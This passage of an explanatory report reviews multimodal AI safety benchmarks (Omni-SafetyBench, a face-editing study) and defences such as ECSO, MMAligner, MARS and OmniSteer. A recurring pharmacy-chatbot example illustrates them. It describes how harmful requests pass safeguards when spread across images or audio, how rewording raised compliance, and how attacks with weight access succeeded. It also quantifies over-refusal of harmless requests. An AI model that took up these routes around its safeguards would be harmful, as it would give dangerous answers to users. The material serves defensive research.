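|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
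| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

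Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro tie for first place in the published scores. If the rates are right, the recomputed scores put Gemini 2.5 Pro first by 0.10 and Gemini 3 Pro level with the open model Qwen3-Omni. Gemini 3 Pro's consistency score also looks too high. Its recomputed scores for one, two and three channels differ enough that its consistency score could be at most about 0.7, even if all the versions within each group had identical scores.

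The scores for the worst versions agree with their rates to within 0.01, so they are on firmer ground.

### A consistent model can be consistently unsafe

Unified-IO2 has the highest consistency score, 0.83, and the lowest safety score, 0.30. It gives harmful answers to about 60% of requests, whatever the input type. Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost as consistent, at 0.82, but gives harmful answers to roughly 10%. The consistency score measures only the spread between versions of a request, so a model that is equally unsafe on all of them can score as high as one that is equally safe.

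A developer could raise the consistency score by making a model less safe. If the pharmacy's bot handled typed and spoken questions as badly as photographed ones, its consistency would rise from 0.60 to 1 while its average safety fell from 0.80 to 0.67. VITA-1.5 has the lowest consistency of the 11 models partly because it does so well on single channels. Consistency is a reasonable goal only if the weaker channels improve and the stronger ones don't get worse.

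### Why the weakest version matters most

An average over 24 versions of a request reflects the results for someone who picks a version at random. But someone who wants a harmful answer and knows which version is most likely to get one will use it every time, and someone who doesn't know can find it by trying a few.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has an average safety score of 0.59, but scores only 0.37 on its weakest input type, noisy speech with text. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weakest on noisy speech with text, but its score falls only from 0.78 to 0.71. Flash gives harmful answers about 28% of the time on average and 50.8% of the time on its weakest input type, compared with about 10% and 16.8% for Pro. The gap between the two models is therefore about 18 percentage points on average, but 34 points for a user who picks the weakest input type.

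The success rate for the worst version can understate how many harmful requests succeed when someone tries several versions of each. If 17% of requests succeed as speech and 10% as images, trying both would succeed on 17% of requests if the image successes were all among the speech successes, and on 27% if the two sets didn't overlap. Omni-SafetyBench includes every request in all 24 versions, so its data could show how many requests succeed in at least one. The published results give only a separate rate for each version, and the highest of these is a minimum for that combined figure.

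The worst case matters less for harm that happens by accident. Suppose the pharmacy receives 900 typed, 80 photographed and 20 spoken dosage questions, and the bot's harmful rates are those in the example above:

| Channel | Questions | Harmful rate | Dosages given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Photographed | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Spoken | 20 | 10% | 2 |

Customers who ask in the usual mix of ways get a dosage 6.3% of the time, while someone who deliberately sends a photograph gets one 20% of the time. Halving the rate of harmful answers to typed questions would prevent about 22 dosages, compared with 8 for photographs. A pharmacy should start with typed questions if it is worried about honest customers, or with photographs if it is worried about deliberate misuse. It could also stop accepting photographs, which would remove that weakness but inconvenience anyone with a legitimate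 picture. Averaging the 24 versions equally suits neither purpose, since few customers would send a picture, a recording and text together.

Pan and colleagues also found that seven of the 11 models did worst on a three-channel version. This is weak evidence that three channels are especially dangerous, because half of the versions have three channels, so five or six models would be expected to do worst on one by chance. The harmful rates are better evidence, because they were higher with three channels than with two in every model except VITA-1.5, where they were about equal.

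Refusals can also vary within a single type of input. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports a November 2026 finding by the evaluation firm Vals that a model's refusals can depend on an image's visual style even when the relevant content stays the same.

### Why developers report smaller gaps

In 2024, OpenAI reported results for GPT-4o that work out to 5% unsafe answers with text and 7% with audio. Unsafe answers were therefore about 40% more common with audio, although the rates are rounded and the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 3 percentage points. Even a 3-point difference is much smaller than the 34-point gap between typed requests and recordings with text in MiniCPM-o-2.6.

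The small and large gaps can both be correct, since much of the difference probably comes from what each test measures. OpenAI's test audio consisted of existing text tests read aloud, so the whole request was in clear speech. Open models such as Qwen2.5-Omni often do well on such tests too. The large gaps appear when the harmful content is in a recording and the text refers to it, which the GPT-4o comparison didn't test.

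Synthetic speech leaves out some of the difficulty of real calls. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety with three of its own voices and with voices based on samples from 27 people in a wide range of countries, and found no difference in the model's behaviour. That is reassuring about accents, but OpenAI acknowledged that its method might miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Customers may well call the pharmacy from a noisy street, and when Pan and colleagues tested noisy speech with text, it was the worst version for both Gemini 2.5 models.

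A test can also show a smaller gap if it counts harmless replies to misheard questions as safe. Results can differ, too, because some products add filters to the model. OpenAI's transcript filter, for example, blocked the output if a spoken request contained erotic or violent language. A test of an open model by itself measures only the model's trained refusals. A fair comparison would test both the model alone and the complete product with the same requests.

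Some harms have no text equivalent, so reading a text safety test aloud would not reveal them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, and it correctly declined such requests 98% of the time, up from 83% in an early version. It also correctly answered 83% of acceptable requests, such as identifying the speaker of a famous quote, up from 70%. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to guess things a voice can't reveal, such as a speaker's intelligence, sexual preference or criminal history, and to answer cautiously about traits such as accent. On a test that combined the two, correct behaviour rose from 60% to 84%.

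### Declining to judge a face but agreeing to edit it

Models that produce both text and images can also be inconsistent in their output. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that two models mostly declined to judge people's sexual orientation from their faces but agreed to edit faces to look gay or straight. Digital Trends reports that the study was accepted for the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026.

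The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. The researchers used 1,002 AI-generated faces and requested eight edits of each, combining "gay" or "straight" with one of four racial or ethnic identities. With a sample of 150 faces, they also asked whether the person was gay or straight, which both models consistently declined to answer. A further question showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay:

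| Model | Declined to compare two faces | Refused to edit AI-generated faces | Refused to edit real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 92% | 0.06% | 2.75% |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 91% | 23.7% | 21.25% |

The middle column combines results for three sets of faces. A small check with 100 photographs of real faces suggests that the models didn't agree to the edits merely because the people were artificial.

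The contrast is clear for Gemini but harder to measure for GPT, which sometimes refused an edit request on one try and accepted it on another. The published figure is the share of requests refused on all five tries. If GPT always treated the same request the same way, its refusal rate on a single try would equal that figure, 24%. If every request instead had a 75% chance of refusal on each independent try, about 24% would still be refused all five times (0.75⁵). The single-try rate could therefore be anywhere between 24% and 75%.

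A developer might treat the two tasks differently on purpose, because guessing a real person's orientation could expose them to harm, while editing an invented face might serve a novel or a film. But GPT's responses to identical requests varied, which doesn't look like a deliberate policy. It also refused edits to "gay" more often than edits to "straight", and edits to Asian and Hispanic identities more often than edits to Black and White ones.

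Datta and colleagues then tested whether the edited images contained consistent signs of orientation, since a model could accept the request but produce images that look the same in both cases. Classifiers trained on the edited images distinguished "gay" from "straight" with 83% to 88% accuracy, but did no better than chance at separating two groups of images with the same label. Cropping the images to the face hardly changed the result. Accuracy fell to 72% on GPT images with fairly neutral expressions, so expressions explain part of the difference.

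The wording of the request partly explains this. After the models added partners and rainbow pins in a pilot, the researchers told them not to add people, flags or symbols. That left mainly the person's appearance to change, so the result doesn't show how often the models would choose a facial stereotype if they could use other cues. They still produced visual signs of sexual orientation, even though, when asked directly, they usually say that no such signs are reliable.

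The stereotypes also appeared in the models' text. The researchers showed the models the edited images, without mentioning the edits, and asked for a short description of each person as a character in a novel. The models more often mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre when faces were edited to look gay, and sports such as soccer when faces were edited to look straight. A filter for explicit claims about orientation would not flag these descriptions, because they can reflect the stereotypes without mentioning orientation.

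Refusals also depended on how the researchers phrased a request. When they asked for a Black person's face, GPT at first refused 79.3% of requests for someone who looked as if they had a criminal record and 17.3% of requests for someone with no record. The researchers then told the models not to add text or police-photo backgrounds, so that classifiers couldn't rely on them. With the new wording, and with a second request framed as character design for a thriller, both models complied more than 97% of the time.

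The researchers ran their main tests in December 2025 and January 2026 through the companies' developer services, and informal repeats up to August 2026 gave similar results. In March 2026, Gemini's consumer website still made such edits, but OpenAI's did not.

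## Attempts to make safeguards consistent, and what they cost

A pharmacy whose chatbot refuses typed dosage questions but answers photographed ones can use one filter for the whole message, convert every input to text, train the model on more types of input, or change how the model represents requests internally. All four methods have helped in some tests, but none has worked equally well on every model and type of input. The drawbacks are that harmless requests get refused, responses are delayed, and the last two methods require access to the model's weights.

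### One filter for the whole message

A joint filter checks text, images and sound together and gives a single verdict, so it can catch harm that depends on the combination. PerceptGuard, which works this way, did well in its developers' own test. Llama Guard 4 also reads text and images together, but it misses most harmful answers after a single image.

Wang and colleagues tested the *OMNIGUARD* classifier that works on a model's internal vectors. All channels meet in the backbone, so one such classifier can in principle cover them all. In practice, the results were very uneven, and these are some of the extremes:

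| Model | Measure | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Harmful text-image-audio requests refused | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Accuracy on OmniBench, a test of general ability | 40.4% | 19.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | Harmless typed requests answered | 73.1% | 17.9% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Harmful typed requests refused (one test set) | 77.8% | 99.3% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Harmful text-image-audio requests refused | 25.5% | 25.4% |

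On MiniCPM-o-2.6, the classifier made responses to typed requests much safer but didn't improve responses to requests that combined three channels, so it widened the gap it was meant to close. However, Wang and colleagues were comparing the classifier with their own method, and its developers might have got better results from it.

An operator would also have to keep the separate filters to catch diluted harm, and using them alongside a joint filter would produce more false alarms. The text and image filters in the earlier example together blocked 19% of harmless messages. Adding a joint filter with PerceptGuard's 8.6% false positive rate would raise this to about 26%, if the errors were independent.

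Filtering the answer avoids much of this trouble. Zhang and colleagues tested MLLM-Protector, which uses one model to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them. Across four models, it raised the average share of harmless answers to unsafe requests with pictures from 77.4% to 98.3%. The researchers still class external safeguards as weak, mainly because refusals rose only from 38.1% to 62.0%. But a rewritten answer can be safe without being a refusal, so harmlessness seems the fairer measure. Llama Guard 3 Vision judged which answers were harmless, and it may be lenient.

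### Turning pictures and speech into text

An operator can caption each picture, transcribe each recording, and give the model only the text, so that the safeguards for typed text apply to every input. In Liu, Shang and colleagues' test of LLaVA, replacing the photograph with a caption removed about nine in ten unsafe answers, about as large an improvement as any method has produced.

If the operator converts images and audio to text before they reach the model, the model can use only what the caption or transcript contains. A chatbot needs the photograph itself to tell a customer whether her tablets are the right colour, and a transcript leaves out the panic in a caller's voice. The operator could convert inputs only for the filter and give the model the originals, but the filter and the model would again receive different versions of the request.

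ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On", converts pictures only when something looks wrong. The model answers the full message and then judges whether its own answer is harmful, without looking at the picture. If it says yes, it writes a caption and answers again from the caption and the question. Three groups have tested ECSO, none of them its developers:

| Tested by | Model | Measure | Before | After |
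|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Harmful answers, picture with text | 62.3% | 33.5% |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Molmo2 | Unsafe images refused | 0.2% | 37.0% |
| D'Incà and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | Unsafe images refused | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA | Harmless answers to unsafe requests | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 Vision | Harmless answers to unsafe requests | 90.0% | 46.4% |

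The last row is strange because a method that replaces only answers judged harmful shouldn't nearly halve the share of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues used their own wording for the self-check and the caption, so their version may have worked badly.

The other differences probably come from the self-check. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, ECSO removed 46% of the harmful answers to pictures with text. If its second answers were harmful as often as the model's answers to typed requests (15.6%), the self-check must have caught about 55% of the harmful first answers. D'Incà and colleagues point out that a check without the picture can't detect harm that only the picture reveals. For example, the answer "Two, every six hours" looks harmless without the picture of the packet.

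### Safety training in more channels

Pan and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on training. They trained copies of MiniCPM-o-2.6, one of the least safe models on their benchmark, on four existing safety datasets. HH-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain only text, while VLGuard and SPA-VL pair text with images. They used VLGuard to train the model to imitate good answers, and the other three for preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely. They also tried three methods that need no training.

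The table gives safety scores, where 1 is best. The pictures show written words and the speech is synthetic. The consistency column applies the benchmark's formula to the four scores in each row:

| Version of the model | Text | Picture and text | Speech and text | Picture, speech and text | Consistency | OmniBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 44.8% |
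| HH-Harmless (text) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 44.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 43.7% |
| VLGuard (image-text) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 43.7% |
| SPA-VL (image-text) | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 42.6% |
| ECSO (no training) | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 44.3% |
| CoCA (no training) | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 43.0% |
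| ShiftDC (no training) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 43.7% |

Image-text training did as well as the best text-only training on typed requests, and much better on everything else. It also helped more with spoken requests, although neither image-text dataset contains speech. ECSO is about as consistent as VLGuard, but its average safety is far lower (0.58 against 0.76).

Pan and colleagues report that each dataset helped most on the kind of input it contained. This is true of the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

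share achieved = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

HH-Harmless achieved 48% of the possible improvement on text and 25% on pictures with text. Its gain in points was larger on pictures with text (0.18) than on text (0.12), because the text score had little room to rise. The proportional comparison is probably better. HH-Harmless removed 63% of the harmful answers to typed requests but 35% of those to pictures with text. VLGuard removed 78% for pictures with text and 59% for all three channels together.

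Training changes how the model responds to the vectors that the training examples produce, and other inputs benefit to the extent that they produce similar vectors. This would explain why text-only training helped more with speech than with pictures, since the vectors for spoken requests are closer to those for typed ones in a similar model. Image-text examples also teach the model to connect a vague question to harmful content elsewhere in the message, which text can't teach. The same skill applies when the harmful content is in a recording.

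Converting the training data to match the test inputs, which should help if unfamiliar inputs are the problem, worked only slightly better than using the unconverted data. Pan and colleagues turned HH-Harmless and VLGuard into text, image-text, audio-text and image-audio-text versions, and trained a separate copy of the model on each of the eight sets. The combination of text, image and audio still achieved the smallest share of its possible improvement.

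The researchers conclude that requests spread across several channels are inherently harder, so the model learns less from the same number of examples. That fits the internal measurements of Qwen2.5-Omni, in which harmful and harmless requests lay closer together when they used several channels. Converted data also repeats old requests in new forms without adding new situations. But the researchers didn't test training a model on all four versions at once or giving it extra examples of the hardest combination.

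General ability fell by only 0.9 to 2.3 points in the trained models. The effect on harmless requests is unknown, because Omni-SafetyBench doesn't contain any. This matters because Zhang and colleagues found that a recipe pairing harmful requests with one stock refusal made models frequently refuse harmless requests too. The models refused 98% to 100% of the requests in two unsafe sets, but their general scores dropped sharply.

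### Changing the model's internal representations

MMAligner, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, trains the model to move harmful requests with pictures across the refusal boundary. It works at the layer that the researchers had used for their measurements. If δ is a request's distance past the boundary, with negative values for requests that fall short, two penalties apply to harmful requests:

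lower-bound penalty = ln(1 + exp(−δ))

upper-bound penalty = the square of δ if δ is positive, otherwise 0

The lower bound pulls requests over the boundary, and the upper bound keeps them from going so far that the model stops producing sensible text. Training minimizes 0.5 times the lower-bound term plus 0.05 times the upper-bound term. In the pharmacy example, the photographed question starts 1 unit short of the boundary, where this total is 0.66. Training moves the question toward a point 1.2 units past the boundary, just inside the refusal region, where the total is smallest at about 0.20. At 5 units past, the total rises to 1.25. Further penalties discourage changes to the vectors of harmless requests.

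Training used 200 pairs of requests and took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The average refusal rate on 772 unsafe requests with pictures rose from 38.1% to 99.8%, while scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%. Refusal rates were only 20% to 81% without the lower bound. Removing the upper bound kept refusals near 100% but reduced general ability.

The judge in this test defined refusal broadly, accepting warnings, redirections and bare descriptions of the picture. In the researchers' earlier experiment, LLaVA refused 6 of 972 unsafe requests with pictures (0.62%). In this one, the same unrepaired model refused 196 of 772 requests taken from that set (25.39%), so the two tests must have counted refusals differently or run the model differently. After the repair, LLaVA-NeXT's published replies to harmful requests are descriptions of the picture. Such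 replies are harmless, but they don't tell a customer to ask a pharmacist.

Refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below 3.33%. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 60 such requests per model, so the true rate could be several times higher. On SaLAD, a set of everyday situations not used in training, the average refusal rate for unsafe requests rose from 23.75% to 75%, but the models still failed to refuse a quarter of them.

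MARS, which D'Incà and colleagues published in June 2026, changes the vectors while the model is answering and leaves the weights unchanged. It uses the refusal direction from typed requests and the coloured-image correction described earlier, so it needs no unsafe pictures. If the corrected vector points at all towards refusal, MARS pushes it further that way. It pushes by the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for harmless typed requests and one for refused ones.

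Suppose the coloured images average (0, 0) in the pharmacy example. The photographed dosage question at (8, 3) is about 7.1 from both typed averages, so the push moves it from position 5 to about 12, past the boundary at 6. An ordinary photograph at (3, 1) is only 2.2 from the harmless average, so it moves from 0.4 to 2.6. The method works if harmless photographs lie near harmless text. A harmless but unusual photograph, far from both averages, gets a long push, so the model may refuse it.

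The main test asked models to describe images:

| Model | Unsafe images refused, before and after | Safe images refused, before and after | Accuracy on MMMU exam questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 18.2%, 43.3% | 0.1%, 1.3% | 39.8%, 39.8% |
| Molmo2 | 0.2%, 68.1% | 0.1%, 7.3% | 50.1%, 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2%, 70.4% | 0.5%, 10.3% | 51.3%, 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2%, 78.5% | 0.1%, 2.2% | 50.8%, 50.8% |
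| Qwen3.5 | 22.9%, 51.1% | 0.1%, 0.6% | 50.8%, 38.2% |

Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images but lost a quarter of its exam score, which D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. A low refusal rate on one kind of harmless input is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another. The gains also carried over unevenly to video. On unsafe videos with harmless-sounding questions, Qwen3-VL's refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The researchers didn't test audio.

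OmniSteer, from Wang and colleagues, covers more channels. They compute a refusal direction for each kind of input and extract the component that the directions share. A small network at each chosen layer then decides how hard to push each request. The networks train on text, audio, text with images and text with video. Averaged over three models and all the tests, refusals of harmful requests rose from 69.9% to 91.2%. The average hides a failure on MiniCPM-o-2.6:

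| Model | Text and video | Text, image and audio | Text, video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 57.9% to 100% | 52.5% to 99.9% | 53.7% to 100% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 84.1% to 99.9% | 64.4% to 99.0% | 54.8% to 99.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 34.6% to 97.8% | 25.5% to 40.9% | 58.4% to 54.9% |

None of the networks had trained on text, image and audio together, but only MiniCPM-o-2.6 failed on requests that combined all three. A short written reminder to behave responsibly raised its refusal rate on these requests to 63.3%, compared with 40.9% under OmniSteer.

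*Transfer Safety Awareness* (September 2026) raised refusals with a vector that comes partly from harmful text. This vector might help when a model detects the danger in a picture but doesn't treat it as a risk. It is less likely to help when the model doesn't detect the danger at all.

A developer can also bring image and text vectors closer together during pretraining, as Yang and colleagues did. This helps but leaves most unsafe answers in place, and an operator with a finished model can't do it. The operator can adjust the connector instead. Zhang and colleagues trained only the connector, with the same 200 pairs that MMAligner used, and refusals reached 70.8% on average. General ability fell by about 10%, so moving all image vectors as they entered the model was less effective and more damaging than moving harmful ones at a later layer.

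### Why the results seem to conflict

Pan and colleagues conclude that methods that intervene only while the model is answering can't repair a badly flawed model, but the newer work reports refusal rates of 90% or more. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each group tested.

MMAligner changes the model's weights, so its success supports Pan and colleagues' view that training works better. The older methods also had mediocre results in Zhang and colleagues' tests. CoCA, which strengthens the influence of a written safety instruction on each word the model generates, lowered average refusals from 38.1% to 27.8%. ShiftDC, which corrects for the picture's estimated effect, raised them to 63.0%. In Pan and colleagues' test of pictures with text, ShiftDC raised refusals from 28.3% to 46.6%. Both groups found that ShiftDC helps but leaves a large gap.

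Results also depend on the model. Pan and colleagues tried repairs only on MiniCPM-o-2.6, the same model on which OmniSteer failed with three channels. They might have been more optimistic had they used Qwen2.5-Omni. MARS requires a backbone with a usable refusal direction, and D'Incà and colleagues warn that it may do worse where that direction is weak.

The tests also differ. MARS had to recognize unsafe images, whereas many Omni-SafetyBench requests separate the harmful content from the question about it. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because OmniSteer did well on divided requests in two models. Still, success on whole images doesn't show that a method can handle divided requests.

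Finally, the large gains reported for MMAligner, MARS and OmniSteer all come from their inventors' own tests, whereas Pan and colleagues had no method of their own to promote. Inventors know how to tune their own method and often have to rebuild the rivals. Zhang and colleagues, for example, couldn't get official code for CoCA and used a simplified version of another competitor. The three new methods' lead over the older ones is uncertain until someone else runs them on the same models and requests. It seems fairly safe to say that newer methods can work well on some models, since the gains are large and appear in several model families.

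### Consistency and over-refusal

A chatbot can always refuse more photographs. The difficulty is to refuse the right ones, especially if harmful and harmless photographs lie close together inside the model. Wang and colleagues show the cost clearly in an experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni, in which they pushed every request equally hard along the shared refusal direction. The requests combined text with an image, audio or video. The last two columns apply the rates to a pharmacy that receives 20 dosage questions and 980 harmless messages, assuming that every dosage question it doesn't refuse gets a dosage:

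| Strength of the push | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Dosages given | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 47 |
| 0.02 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 1.5 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 1.1 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 46.2% | 0.04 | 527 |

The weakest push is a good trade-off, since it prevents nearly three dosages while refusing 15 more customers. Going from 0.02 to 0.05 prevents less than half a dosage more and turns away another 112 customers. At the weakest setting, the direction taken from text alone did almost as well as the shared one. With it, the model refused 91.9% of harmful requests and answered 93.7% of harmless ones, the same share as with the shared direction. The shared direction mainly helps at higher strengths, which few operators would choose.

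Letting the small networks choose the strength avoids the worst of this, but it can still increase refusals of harmless requests in a channel that was already fairly safe. With the full OmniSteer method, Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals of harmless requests rose from 14.3% to 22.8% for text and from 14.0% to 24.0% for speech, but stayed at 1.5% for pictures with text. The requests differ between channels, so these rates don't directly measure a gap between them. Still, fixing the safeguards for photographs could make the pharmacy's chatbot refuse more harmless requests from customers who type.

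Refusing harmful requests equally across channels can also create a new inequality. Suppose that after a repair the pharmacy's bot refuses 90% of dosage questions on both channels, but now refuses 3% of harmless typed messages and 20% of harmless photographs. A customer who can't easily type then gets much poorer service. Developers should therefore report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests on every channel. OmniSteer does so for text, speech and pictures with text. For the three-channel requests, where it claims its most striking gains, its only evidence that harmless use doesn't suffer is that OmniBench accuracy held up.

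### Delay, access to weights, and harms with no text version

Zhang and colleagues measured the delay that each method adds, averaged over their test requests:

| Method | Extra time per request | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| MLLM-Protector | 8.8 seconds | None (uses published detectors) |
| ECSO | 7.0 seconds | None |
| CoCA | 0.3 seconds | None |
| Written reminder | 0.01 seconds | None |
| Ordinary safety training | None | 0.2 processor-hours |
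| MMAligner | None | 0.1 processor-hours |

A seven-second silence is long for a phone call. The delay may be shorter in normal use, because ECSO writes a caption and a second answer only when its self-check flags the first answer, which seldom happens with ordinary customers. But the self-check runs every time, and the application has to hold back the first answer until the check finishes.

A pharmacy that rents a commercial model can't use MMAligner, MARS or OmniSteer, because all three need access to the model's internals. It can still add filters, convert inputs and write reminders. A reminder takes almost no effort to add and sometimes works well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised refusals from 36.5% to 78.0% in Qwen2.5-VL but lowered them slightly in LLaVA. A reminder can also make ordinary answers less accurate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one lowered Baichuan-Omni-1.5's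 accuracy on OmniBench from 31.2% to 17.3%.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove every safeguard except those built into the weights, and further training can weaken even those. After further training on 1,000 ordinary examples, models repaired with MMAligner still refused 83.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 44.3% for models with ordinary safety training. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their own repaired models with full access to the weights, the attacks succeeded up to 30% of the time, depending on the attack and the model.

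All the methods that borrow refusals from text can only restore refusals the model learned from text. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues exclude harms that exist only in pictures, such as sexually explicit images, from MMAligner's scope. The same limit applies to recognizing a stranger by voice, because a transcript contains nothing for a text filter to catch and typed requests offer no equivalent example to learn from. OpenAI dealt with that case by training GPT-4o directly to refuse such requests. A developer has to identify each such harm and collect examples in the channel where it occurs.
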